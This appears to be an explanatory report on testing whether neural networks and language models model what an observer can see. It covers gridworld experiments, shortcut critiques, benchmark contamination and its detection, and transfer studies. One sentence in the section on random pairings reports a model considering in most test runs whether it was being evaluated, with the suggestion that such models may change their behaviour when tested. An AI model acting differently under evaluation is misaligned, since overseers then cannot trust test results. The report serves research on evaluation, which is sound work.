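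In the first experiment, networks trained on every trial with the observer absent, every trial with it present, or both. They reached at least 97% accuracy on the conditions they had trained on. A network can therefore do well at this task without special machinery, but its score is weak evidence of how it does so. Each network processed 1.28 million examples drawn from at most 47,040 different trials, so it saw each trial at least 27 times on average. Michelson and colleagues accept that networks trained on the full range of trials may have succeeded by memorising rules for particular situations.

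The second experiment trained networks on one condition at a time. Most networks trained on a condition without an observer did badly on other conditions without an observer. These trials have no observer's view to consider and the larger treat is always correct, so the networks had probably lost track of the treats when events came in an unfamiliar order. Poor transfer between conditions with an observer could have the same cause.

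The team also looked for a pattern suggested by the chimpanzee research, in which animals coped with one piece of food but not with two pieces about which the dominant knew different things. If networks were similar, training on observers whose knowledge differed between the two treats should have helped with observers whose knowledge was the same for both, more than training in the opposite direction. The opposite direction worked better on average, by 10.2 percentage points, but the difference varied so much between pairs of conditions (standard deviation 21.3 points) that the average means little.

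The third experiment removed most of the problem with tracking treats. Each of nine training sets contained every trial without an observer, plus the trials with an observer in one state of informedness. The trials without an observer gave the networks practice with the full range of events. One set resembled the training that Penn and Povinelli had proposed for animals, in which an animal first collects food alone, then learns to give way to a dominant that has seen everything, and only then faces dominants that have missed something. Networks trained on this set did not transfer well to misinformed or uninformed observers.

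Because the opponent always goes for the larger treat, a simple rule fits every trial in that training set: take the smaller treat if there is an opponent, and the larger one if there isn't. A chimpanzee would come to the experiment with years of experience of what other animals can and can't see, and Penn and Povinelli's early stages only check that it can use this experience. A network that starts from random values has had no chance to learn that the wall makes any difference to the opponent, so its failure is better evidence about this training set than about what such networks could represent.

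A tenth training set was fairer because a network could have learned from it that missing an event changes where the observer goes. It included observers that were correctly informed about both treats, misinformed about both, or uninformed about both. The new conditions combined these states. For example, in one the observer knew where the larger treat was but had never seen the smaller one. A network could do well on most of the training set by taking the larger treat whenever the wall had hidden an event, but this rule would give the wrong answer for that observer.

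Across all ten sets, accuracy was generally close to perfect on conditions where the best choice was similar to the one in training, and low elsewhere. Every network that had not trained on the condition with the most accidents did poorly on it. Michelson and colleagues conclude that their network tends to learn "shallow mechanical patterns" rather than make accurate inferences. The evidence supports this for one small architecture trained on correct answers, but it doesn't show whether a larger network, or one with more varied experience, would do better. Michelson and colleagues also suggest reversing the roles of player and opponent to test whether a network can apply its own experience to someone else. *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, by Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, studies this subject with a modular design.

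### When the best choice stays the same

The second experiment shows how good transfer can mislead. Some networks trained only on trials without an observer, in a condition with more swaps than average, so they can't have learned to model one. Yet they did well on two conditions in which an observer had a false belief about the larger treat. They had learned to find the larger treat, which was also the right choice when the observer was looking for it in the wrong place.

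The networks' success with the misinformed observer doesn't alone show that they understood false beliefs. A network could succeed in those conditions either by modeling the observer or by following the rule "take the larger treat", so the scores are no better as evidence than scores on familiar trials.

Networks with matching training scores can also have learned different rules. Three networks trained with a fully informed observer all reached high accuracy on that condition. When the observer still knew where the larger treat was but had a false belief about the smaller one, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The smaller treat was the best choice in both conditions, so the networks had evidently learned different ways of choosing it, some of which stopped working when the events changed.

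### Machine Theory of Mind

The best-known earlier attempt emphasized new individuals much more. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network called ToMnet that watches simulated characters move around a grid and predicts what they will do. The paper calls ToMnet the observer and the characters agents. This report reverses these labels, calling ToMnet the agent because its abilities are being tested, and the characters the observers because the test concerns what they can see.

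ToMnet has three parts. One summarises how an observer behaved in past episodes, another summarises what it has done so far in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the observer's next moves. ToMnet receives the whole grid as input and takes no actions.

An early experiment used agents that moved at random, but some nearly always moved in the same direction while others varied a lot. A ToMnet trained on one kind predicted new agents of that kind better than agents of the other kind. A ToMnet trained on both kinds could predict both.

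Later experiments used observers that were trained networks. Some were blind, some could see a five-by-five window of squares but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these observers and tested it on 120 new ones of the same three kinds. ToMnet inferred each observer's kind from its past behaviour and predicted its movements accordingly.

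The false-belief test used observers with sight and memory. Each had to reach a starred square before returning to its favourite object, and there was a one-in-ten chance that the objects would swap places when it reached the square. If the swap happened outside its field of view, the observer kept heading for the old location. ToMnet, which could see the swap, correctly predicted that observers would react much more to nearby swaps than to distant ones, though it did not learn a sharp boundary at the edge of the field of view. When trained on observers with fields of view of different sizes, it adjusted its predictions to each observer's range, which it had to infer from past behaviour.

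Rabinowitz and colleagues then removed all swaps from training, so ToMnet had no training examples of an observer acting on a belief that a swap had made false. Its predictions still followed the same pattern. This tested an unseen state of informedness, and unlike most of the networks in Standoff, ToMnet passed when the right prediction had changed. The observer normally goes to where its favourite object is, but after a distant swap it goes to where the object used to be.

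However, distance alone determined what the observers could see, because they saw everything inside their window and nothing outside it. ToMnet could have learned that an observer's next step depends on nearby squares and on objects it has already passed. This rule held in training and also gives the right prediction after a swap. For observers with different window sizes, only the distance in the rule has to change. To separate this rule from an observer model, the team would have needed to place an object near the observer but hidden from it, such as behind a screen.

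The outcome also had no effect on ToMnet, so the experiments could not test whether it would use a prediction in more than one way. A paper on a later version, ToMnet-N, concludes that the network's performance comes mainly from pattern recognition rather than from inferring mental states (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025).

### An agent that acts for itself

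In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play the subordinate in a simplified feeding contest with a single piece of food. The network took actions, had its own limited view and learned from rewards. It gained 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant could not see the food, and lost 1,000 points if the dominant could. A script controlled the dominant, which could see everything in the half of the grid it faced.

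They compared four versions of the network, which combined either a map with fixed compass directions or a self-centred view with either compass-based or self-centred actions. The version with a self-centred view and self-centred actions learned best. It ate the food on 93.38% of trials when the dominant couldn't see it, and left it alone on 99.3% of trials when the dominant could. The version with a self-centred view and compass-based actions ate only 32.59% of the food it should have eaten. But in a simpler task, where the network only had to report whether the dominant could see the food, it learned faster with the fixed map. Much of the difference in the full task was therefore due to the difficulty of steering, which is unrelated to what the dominant can see.

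The final test covered every permitted starting layout of the same game but included none of the six kinds of novelty. The dominant, its eyesight, the rewards and the available actions were the same as during the 20 million steps of training.

Labash and colleagues also trained a simple decoder to predict from a network's internal activity whether the dominant could see the food. The decoder was reliable for three of the four versions. This is limited evidence that the networks represented the dominant's view, because the reward depended on whether the dominant could see the food. Any network that succeeded had to compute this somehow, and it could have used a rule about positions and angles instead.

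Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which is knowing whether someone else can see an object, from level 2, which is knowing how it looks to them. In an April 2020 preprint, Labash and colleagues wrote that their agents had mastered level 1. In the version published that July, they made the more cautious claim that the agents had mastered tasks used to probe level 1, and added that the agents used simpler cues. In both versions they called the achievement "level 0", because children and chimpanzees pass level 1 tasks without being trained on them.

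### The shortcut critique

Three of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022), a critique of this line of research. They worry about shortcuts, simple decision rules that earn a high score without the process the experimenters had in mind. Networks learn shortcuts even when recognising objects, for instance by relying on the background of a picture. Aru and colleagues expect the problem to be even greater in tasks about other minds.

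They list a possible shortcut for each of several well-known tasks. In their own feeding contest, the network could combine the dominant's position and direction with the position of the food. In ToMnet's false-belief test, it could use positions and distances. In games where players choose whether to cooperate, it could copy the other player's last move. Three characters that must spread out over three landmarks could use the starting layout to decide where to go. Even in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints about hidden cards, a network could exploit statistical regularities in play.

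Aru and colleagues call these potential shortcuts and say they have not shown that any network used them. This leaves their critique open to Halina's objection to rules that a sceptic writes after seeing the results. A suggested shortcut becomes a real rival explanation when someone tests a prediction derived from it, as Standoff makes possible for the rule "take the larger treat".

The grid in the feeding contest contained no obstacles, so the dominant's position and direction completely determined what it could see. The supposed shortcut was therefore a correct account of visual access, and no trial in that grid could have distinguished the shortcut from an observer model. An opaque barrier like the one in the chimpanzee experiments would have made such a test possible by hiding food that lay in front of the dominant.

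Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in open-ended environments with many tasks and many other characters, and using tests like Sally–Anne only for evaluation, since children don't learn about minds by practising that test. They also recommend removing the part of a network that seems to represent another's view and checking whether the agent can still do the task. If it can, either the agent was using a shortcut or the task didn't need that part. If it can't, the agent needs that part, but the part might still be computing angles. The evidence that it represents another's view would be stronger if removing it also disrupted the agent's behaviour with new barriers and new responses.

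### Unseen observers in recent studies

By 2026, testing agents with unfamiliar partners had become common in work on cooperation. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent with copies of itself, then paired it with models from other families in a cooking game. The training raised its average score with one unfamiliar partner by 17.3 points. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network that estimates which of several predefined intentions a partner has, such as going to pick up an onion. These studies make it harder to argue that trained agents only learn the habits of particular partners. But an agent can cooperate better by predicting a partner's next move from its recent ones, so a higher score in a cooking game isn't evidence that the agent represents what its partner can see.

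In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested new individuals and new beliefs together. Their network watches simulated pedestrians and predicts which of 24 places each is going to. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed and go somewhere else instead. Training covered 15 pedestrians and eight patterns of belief. During training, the team supplied the pedestrians' actual beliefs and preferences, and the network had separate channels to represent the two.

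The network transferred well. Given a complete route, it predicted the destination correctly on 55.6% of trips by familiar pedestrians with familiar patterns of belief, and on 55.9% of trips by new pedestrians with two new patterns of belief. A similar network, which was trained with the same signals but did not have to base its predictions on the belief and preference channels, was correct on 44.9% of the same new trips.

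The belief channel contributed little to this apparent success with an unseen state of informedness. The network was poor at identifying which places a pedestrian believed to be closed. It scored 33.3% on a measure that combines how many of these places it found with how many of its guesses were right. Calling every place open would score zero. When the team removed the belief channel and retrained the network, its accuracy changed by at most one percentage point for both familiar and new pedestrians. Removing the preference channel reduced accuracy much more.

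A comparison halfway along the route supports the same conclusion. With new pedestrians and new patterns of belief, the network predicted the destination correctly on 38.0% of trips. A hand-built calculation that didn't represent beliefs was right on 39.8%, using only how often each pedestrian had visited each place and how directly the route so far led there. Doering and colleagues did find that marking a place as closed in the belief channel made the network less likely to predict it as the destination, so the channel affects the predictions even though the network can do about as well without it. The pedestrians' beliefs are about which places are open, and they don't come from seeing or failing to see something, so the study doesn't test whether a network can work out what someone knows from what they were able to see.

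## Why novelty is hard to certify after web-scale training

Michelson and colleagues could check whether a trial was new to their networks because they had a list of all 47,040 possible trials and knew which ones they had used in training. Nobody has such a list for a leading language model. Some training runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). Text on that scale will include the Sally–Anne test and its answer, as well as the rules that sceptics proposed and the trials that defenders designed to exclude those rules.

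A language model may therefore choose correctly because it has read what the correct choice is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that published theory-of-mind tests were probably in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4. For this reason, *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that passing such a test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a theory of mind.

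Quesque and Rossetti (2020) proposed two criteria for a valid theory-of-mind task, and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) applies them to language models. The task must require the agent to distinguish someone else's mental state from its own knowledge, and the experimenter must rule out simpler processes, such as matching keywords. Anyone can check the first criterion by reading the task, but checking the second requires some knowledge of the training data, because it depends on what the agent could have learned beforehand.

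### Four levels of overlap

Suppose a written test item describes the misinformed condition of the chimpanzee experiment, in which the dominant chimpanzee doesn't see a banana being moved from one bag to the other. The item asks where the subordinate should go. Training data can overlap with this item at four levels.

| Level | What the training data contain | How a model could answer without an observer model |
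|---|---|---|
| Same text | The item and its answer | Recall the answer |
| Paraphrase | The same story and answer in other words | Recognise the story and recall the answer |
| Same structure, new details | A solved problem about a clerk who misses a file being moved between drawers, while a colleague wants to get to it first | Match the animals and bags to the people and drawers |
| General knowledge | Ordinary writing in which people miss things that happen behind walls and doors | Apply a rule about lines of sight |

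If the training data contain the item and its answer, a correct response is almost no evidence of an observer model. A paraphrase in the data is nearly as bad, since language models are good at recognising the same story in other words. It is less of a problem if the data contain the item without its answer.

Solved problems with the same structure are harder to avoid, because most false-belief stories share the plot of the Sally–Anne test. A model that has read many of these stories could learn that the character looks in the first place mentioned, an even simpler rule than the one about marks on places.

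Contamination makes success on a test weaker evidence that an agent models its observer. It doesn't show that the agent lacks such a model, because the agent might have built one from the test stories in its training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much training on solved problems of the same kind can raise test scores. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. In one experiment, they used MuSR, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) of stories that require several steps of reasoning. They further trained Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items. Its accuracy on those items rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It rose just as much on another 125 items whose duplicates it had not seen.

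A second experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. For each of the 125 items, the team mixed four duplicates into 10,000 ordinary training examples, about the rate they had estimated for a programming benchmark in Olmo 3's data. On the other 125 items, models trained this way scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without duplicates. This held for Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, although part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

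The effect varied between benchmarks. Semantic duplicates barely helped with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and duplicates altered in three ways at once lowered accuracy by more than eight points. False-belief stories are more like MuSR's stories than like logic puzzles, so semantic duplicates seem likely to raise accuracy on them too, but these experiments were not designed to test theory of mind.

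### The dispute over general knowledge

Knowing that walls block sight is different from having seen a solved problem, and it's debatable whether knowing about walls undermines a claim that a model represents its observer.

Prior knowledge about sight arguably doesn't disqualify an agent, because any observer model has to be built from such knowledge. An agent that doesn't know what walls do cannot work out what someone behind a wall can see, so no agent could pass a test that required it to know nothing about sight. Nobody thinks that the chimpanzees' experience with obstacles and rivals disqualifies them.

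Some evidence also suggests that training on texts about similar subjects doesn't inflate scores the way duplicates do. Spiesberger and colleagues further trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its training data that were closest to MuSR items without being duplicates. Its accuracy was 69% with one set of texts and 65% with another, compared with 66% before. However, this was a small addition for a model already trained on a large part of the web, so we can infer little from it about how much the earlier training contributed to the model's accuracy.

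The bag over the Guesser's head was a useful cue because the chimpanzees had presumably not learned what people with bags over their heads do next. The opposing argument is that a language model has been trained on text about bags, blindfolds, closed eyes, frosted glass and people staring at their phones, often with an account of what those people then did. Each account links a visible situation directly to behaviour, so a model could learn the abstract rule about lines of sight, or thousands of narrower rules, without representing what anyone sees.

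The earlier ratio of 10 to 1 against rule-followers as a group assumed that a rule-follower had a 1 in 10 chance of having learned the abstract rule. If web text raises that chance to 9 in 10, the same 17 successes favour the observer model by only 1.1 to 1.

The two arguments are compatible. A model's general knowledge is no reason to doubt that it has an observer model, but such knowledge should help models without one perform better. This weakens the evidence most on trials where a rule about lines of sight gives the right answer. An experimenter can reduce the problem by using trials where that rule fails, but no choice of trial helps if the model has already read the answer.

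### How experimenters look for overlap

The simplest way to check whether a test is new is to search the training data for its words. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable, most of it from the web. They divided each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in a given collection of text. In one large collection intended for training language models, they found that 27.7% of the items they sampled from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty. Most of the dirty items in that collection (82.6%) appeared with their answers, in the same form as in the benchmark.

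This method misses paraphrases and can even miss a match when only the capitalization differs. The result also depends on which text the experimenter searches. Xu and colleagues found 2.7% of the SQuAD passages in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in the next.

Embedding search is better at finding paraphrases and shared structure. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, comprising 1% of the text from the first phase of training and all the text from later phases. They then had a language model judge whether the closest matches to each test item were semantic duplicates. It identified at least one duplicate for every test item in MBPP, a benchmark of simple programming tasks, and for 76% of the competition programming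 problems from CodeForces.

Using string matching, Xu and colleagues had found no more than 1.4% of MBPP items in any of the four collections they reported together. The two teams searched different text and used different definitions, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.4% and 100%. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran the duplicates they had found through the filters that developers use to clean training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

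An embedding search can also miss matches that are in the training data. Checking only the closest match would have found a duplicate for 28% of the CodeForces problems, compared with 76% when the team checked the closest 100. The judge also missed 30% of the cases in which people thought a training example posed a more general problem that included the CodeForces one. The relevant text may not even look like a problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data among what can remain after developers remove the original questions. For the feeding contest, a paragraph explaining why a subordinate should go for hidden food would reveal the answer without posing the question.

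When the training data are secret, outsiders have to look for traces in the model's behaviour. Most statistical tests rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on, and compare the suspect items with similar items the model can't have seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One method gave false alarms when the two sets of items differed in style. Another generated its own comparison texts, which were too poor to be useful when the set was the size of a benchmark. The third checked whether showing a model other items from the same set made its predictions worse. In one experiment it reported contamination in all 32 cases, although 16 were clean.

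Tests that use only a model's replies, without its probabilities, do no better than chance at detecting whether a text was in the training data, according to Janicki and Kanoulas (2026) in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training texts leave such faint traces because the training sets are enormous, the model passes over each text only a few times, and new text often resembles old text, which blurs the line between seen and unseen text.

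A test that finds nothing may therefore mean that the items are clean or that the test is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for telling how weak:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of test items, and $e$ is the average shift, in standard deviations, that training on an item causes in whatever the test measures. $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest share of contaminated items that the test would detect 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate.

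Shihab and colleagues trained one small model on 200 SQuAD items, with four copies of each, and measured the shift. The shift was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for copies with the words reordered, and about zero for the answers alone. Putting these values into the formula gives the shares below.

| What the model trained on | 20 test items | 100 test items | 400 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
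| Exact copies | 55% | 25% | 12% |
| Paraphrases | 79% | 36% | 18% |
| Words in a different order | Not reliable even at 100% | 57% | 28% |
| Answers alone | No detectable share | No detectable share | No detectable share |

In a 20-item transfer test, then, more than half the items could be exact copies of training text before a detection test was likely to reveal the copying. Even more copying could probably go undetected, because the formula is too optimistic for small numbers of items. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose how many items to test, the chance of detection was between 1% and 74% in nine valid comparisons, instead of the intended 80%. A larger model may retain clearer traces of its training text. But estimating $e$ for it would require items that were definitely in its training data and similar items that definitely weren't, which outsiders seldom have for a closed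 model.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data remain the most reliable basis for calling a test clean. Spiesberger and colleagues used such records to find exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's data, an error its developers then corrected. But the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, and a search of public web text can't cover licensed books or synthetic problems a company may have added. Even for Olmo 3, the embedding search left out 99% of the text from the first phase.

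### A limit that more trials cannot raise

Nobody can be certain that the items are new, so the likelihood ratio has to account for possible contamination. Earlier, 17 successes out of 20 favoured the observer-model hypothesis by about 220 to 1, assuming that a rule-follower could only guess. Let $q$ be the probability that the items were contaminated, and suppose that contamination would let a rule-follower score as well as an agent with an observer model.

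The probability of the result for a rule-follower is then a weighted average. With probability $q$ it equals the probability for an agent with an observer model, and with probability $1-q$ it equals the probability for an agent that guesses. If $R$ is the ratio for clean items, dividing through gives

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{q + (1-q)/R}$$

More trials with the same success rate make $R$ larger and $(1-q)/R$ smaller, but they don't change the first term, so the ratio can never exceed $1/q$.

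| Probability of contamination | 17 of 20 correct | 34 of 40 correct | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 to 1 | 50,000 to 1 | None |
| 0.01 | 69 to 1 | Just under 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

If someone initially considers the rule 100 times as probable as the observer model, and $q$ is 0.5, they would still consider the rule 50 times as probable after a million trials. At that point, reducing $q$ is more useful than running more trials.

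The limit applies when contamination affects all the items together, as it does when they share a structure and the training data contain solved problems with that structure. More trials do help when contamination comes from copies of individual items, because a rule-follower is unlikely to have seen nearly all of them. If each item independently has a 50% chance of being in the training data, 17 successes out of 20 favour the observer model by about 5 to 1, and 34 out of 40 by about 25 to 1.

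The limit also rests on a worst-case assumption about the effect of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found gains of about 11 percentage points at a realistic level of contamination, which would raise a guessing agent's accuracy from 50% to 61%. Even if contamination were certain, 17 successes would then favour the observer model by about 16 to 1, and further trials would raise the ratio. This may overstate the strength of the test, though, because false-belief stories are simpler than MuSR's, and a language model's training data will have included many more of them than the few duplicates in that experiment.

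The more likely a search is to detect contamination, the more $q$ falls when the search finds none. Suppose $q$ is 0.5 beforehand and the search never gives a false alarm. If the search would detect 90% of cases, finding nothing lowers $q$ to 0.09 and raises the limit to 11 to 1. If it would detect only 6.5%, the share of duplicates that the best filter removed, $q$ falls to 0.48 and the limit stays at about 2 to 1.

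### Making items new after training

Experimenters can write their own items and keep them private. For a 2024 study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks. This largely removes the risk that a model has read the same text, at least until someone publishes the items or sends them to a company that might keep them for training. But private items can still share structure with items the model has seen. Olmo 3's scores rose even on the MuSR items whose duplicates it had not seen, which were effectively private.

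Computers can write such items in unlimited numbers. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) presents StorySim, a program that generates theory-of-mind stories without a language model. An experimenter can therefore use each story once and discard it. This is a good defence against memorised items, but stories from one generator are likely to share structures, and those structures may be in the training data.

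Experimenters can also use events from after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. But this material can stop being new once later crawls collect it. Xu and colleagues found none of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, in two older collections of text, but they found 10% of them in a crawl from early 2025. They also found that papers and blogs had spread items from other benchmarks by quoting them as examples. An experimenter must therefore know the true cutoff, including any later training, and must prevent the model from searching the web. New events also tend to have old structures. For example, a story might have a minister leave the room before the result of last week's vote changed. The names are new, but the minister makes the same mistake as Sally in the Sally-Anne test of false belief.

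Inventing an observer goes further, because it changes what the observer can see. Suppose a test describes an animal that sees through wood but not through glass. A model that relies on stories about people will get the animal's view wrong. But the description has to state what the animal can see through, so a model could replace "wood" with "glass" in the usual rule about lines of sight. Its training data also includes plenty of science fiction and fantasy about X-ray vision and invisibility cloaks. The experimenter could leave out the description and have the model infer the animal's eyesight from its past behaviour, as ToMnet did, but then the model might succeed by predicting the animal's choices from its earlier ones.

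The strongest guarantee of novelty comes from pairings drawn at random after training. For example, a feeding contest could use a red screen and a blue screen that both look opaque from a distance, with a coin toss deciding which one is transparent to anyone standing close behind it. The agent can find out by standing behind each screen, and must then decide where the dominant competitor can see food. Even web-scale training data can't contain the result of a coin toss made after training.

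The number of tosses used to assign the colours matters more than the number of trials. Suppose an agent assumes that red screens are opaque, perhaps because red often means "stop", and otherwise follows the rule about lines of sight. If a single toss sets the colours for the whole test, that assumption has a 50% chance of being correct, so the ratio cannot exceed 2 to 1 even after a thousand trials. With ten independent pairings, the chance that a fixed set of assumptions is right about all of them is 1 in 1,024. A language model allows an even simpler check that would not work with a chimpanzee. The experimenter can clear the model's memory of the first test and run it again with the colours reversed, so that any fixed assumption must fail in one of the two runs.

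Such an artificial task may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Randomly pairing a colour with a property certifies that the pairing is new, but not that the type of problem is. Psychologists have published experiments with the same design, including versions of the goggles test, and have explained what a subject should do to pass. A model that has read them could have learned a template in which it finds out which barrier blocks its own view, then acts as if that barrier blocks everyone else's. The template works with any colours, so more coin tosses would not expose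 it. If $q$ is now the probability that a rule-follower has learned the template, the ratio for the whole test is again at most $1/q$.

This kind of overlap counts less clearly against the model. An agent that recalls an answer isn't reasoning about the observer, whereas one that applies the template uses what it has seen for itself to work out what someone else can see. An agent that could do this across many barriers and responses would have something close to an observer model, wherever it got the template. But a single task with coloured screens doesn't show that an agent can do this.

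To certify that a type of problem is new to a model, an experimenter would have to control the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues note that nobody has yet tried a true hold-out for language models, in which training and test data are strictly separated and outsiders can verify the separation in an open corpus. For observer modelling, developers would have to remove every solved problem of the relevant type, and every discussion of one, while keeping ordinary writing about people who see some things and miss others. Current filters are far from good enough for this. Until they improve, the closest alternative is to train a small model from scratch on text that people have checked, but such a model may fail the test because it lacks general knowledge.

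## Transfer tests on language models

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models had started to pass false-belief tasks. In the version he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. Later in February 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail them. In one task, a person reads a misleading label on a bag without being able to see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had fooled the person. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that he found many such cases. The change affects what the person can see but leaves almost all the wording the same, so a model that follows the familiar plot will answer incorrectly.

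### Newer models and altered stories

Ullman's stories have been online since 2023, and newer models may have trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new stories for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), two for each of seven alterations. They tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. A model got full marks if its answer and explanation were both correct, and half marks for coming close.

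On ten of the 14 stories, Claude got full marks every time with reasoning on and 70% of the marks with reasoning off. In the other four stories, the object was in a transparent container or on top of something, so anyone in the room could see it. Every model scored zero on all four, except GPT-5, which got half marks on the two with a transparent container.

In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude correctly noted that Adu had missed the move, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. It overlooked what Adu would see when he came back.

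De Haan and colleagues think such stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene, and doubt that the model was matching a learned pattern. Claude's description of the story makes a learned pattern at least as likely. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that recognises a plot may not work out what the character can see. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2025 finding that many errors on Ullman's tasks disappear when the experimenter states what the alteration implies. The models could often use a fact about what a character can see even when they had failed to infer it.

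Four stories is a small sample, and someone could reasonably argue that Adu would head for the chest before noticing the flower. The models also date from 2025, so later models may do better.

### Two studies that trained models on belief questions

Another way to test transfer is to train a model on some belief questions and test it on others. Two 2025 studies did this with reinforcement learning and reached apparently opposite conclusions. Both used questions of different orders. "Where does Amy think the cake is?" is a first-order question, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is?" is second-order, and each further order adds a person.

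In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 questions, none beyond the third order, in the style of Hi-ToM, a benchmark of template-written stories in which people enter a room, move an object and leave. Another 1,200 questions came from ExploreToM, which uses a search program to create difficult stories. Training rewarded correct answers in the required format.

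The best model on Hi-ToM was a 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs. Its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 84.5%, compared with 69.0% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Most Hi-ToM questions are of orders the model had trained on, so a separate set of 600 fourth-order questions is the better test of transfer. The model's accuracy on that set rose from 17.8% to 94.5%.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of three sources: Hi-ToM questions up to the third order, ExploreToM, and FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave. Each source supplied 900 training questions. They held out the fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, the OpenToM benchmark, and the FANToM questions that ask for a list of the characters who know something.

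| Test | What was new | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-order questions (Lu and colleagues) | A longer chain of beliefs | 17.8% | 94.5% |
| Fourth-order questions (Sarangi and Salam) | A longer chain of beliefs | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| ExploreToM in natural prose (Lu and colleagues) | The wording | 41.5% | 77.2% |
| ToMi (Lu and colleagues) | The dataset, with similar sentences and plots | 54.9% | 81.1% |
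| OpenToM (Sarangi and Salam) | The style of story and some kinds of question | 59.2% | 56.9% to 61.8% |
| FANToM lists (Sarangi and Salam) | The form of the answer | 43.0% | 40.9% to 45.9% |

The studies report almost identical fourth-order results. Lu and colleagues found gains wherever the new questions were structured like the old ones. ToMi is a different dataset, but its stories also consist of short sentences about people who enter rooms, move objects and leave. OpenToM has longer stories written by a language model, and some of its questions are about how full or accessible a character thinks a container is.

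Sarangi and Salam trained one of their models on the same two sources that Lu and colleagues used, but with fewer questions and with the ExploreToM stories in natural prose. It scored 61.2% on OpenToM, two points above the untrained model, and 24.0% on FANToM, three points below it. The models that did well on ToMi might therefore have failed on these tests too.

The failure on OpenToM is ambiguous, because a model could track beliefs well and still misjudge how full a container is. The failure on the lists is stronger evidence that the models did not learn to track beliefs. Models trained on FANToM got at least 91% of its two-choice questions right but did not improve at listing who knew what in the same kind of conversation. Lists are harder to get right, but a model that had learned to track who knew what should have improved at least a little. The untrained model got only 27% of the two-choice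 questions right, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may have come from learning to reverse a habitual answer.

Training on FANToM alone may be an exception, since it raised accuracy on OpenToM's first-order location questions from 79% to 90%. But this comparison was one of many and used only 100 questions, and accuracy on the second-order version fell slightly.

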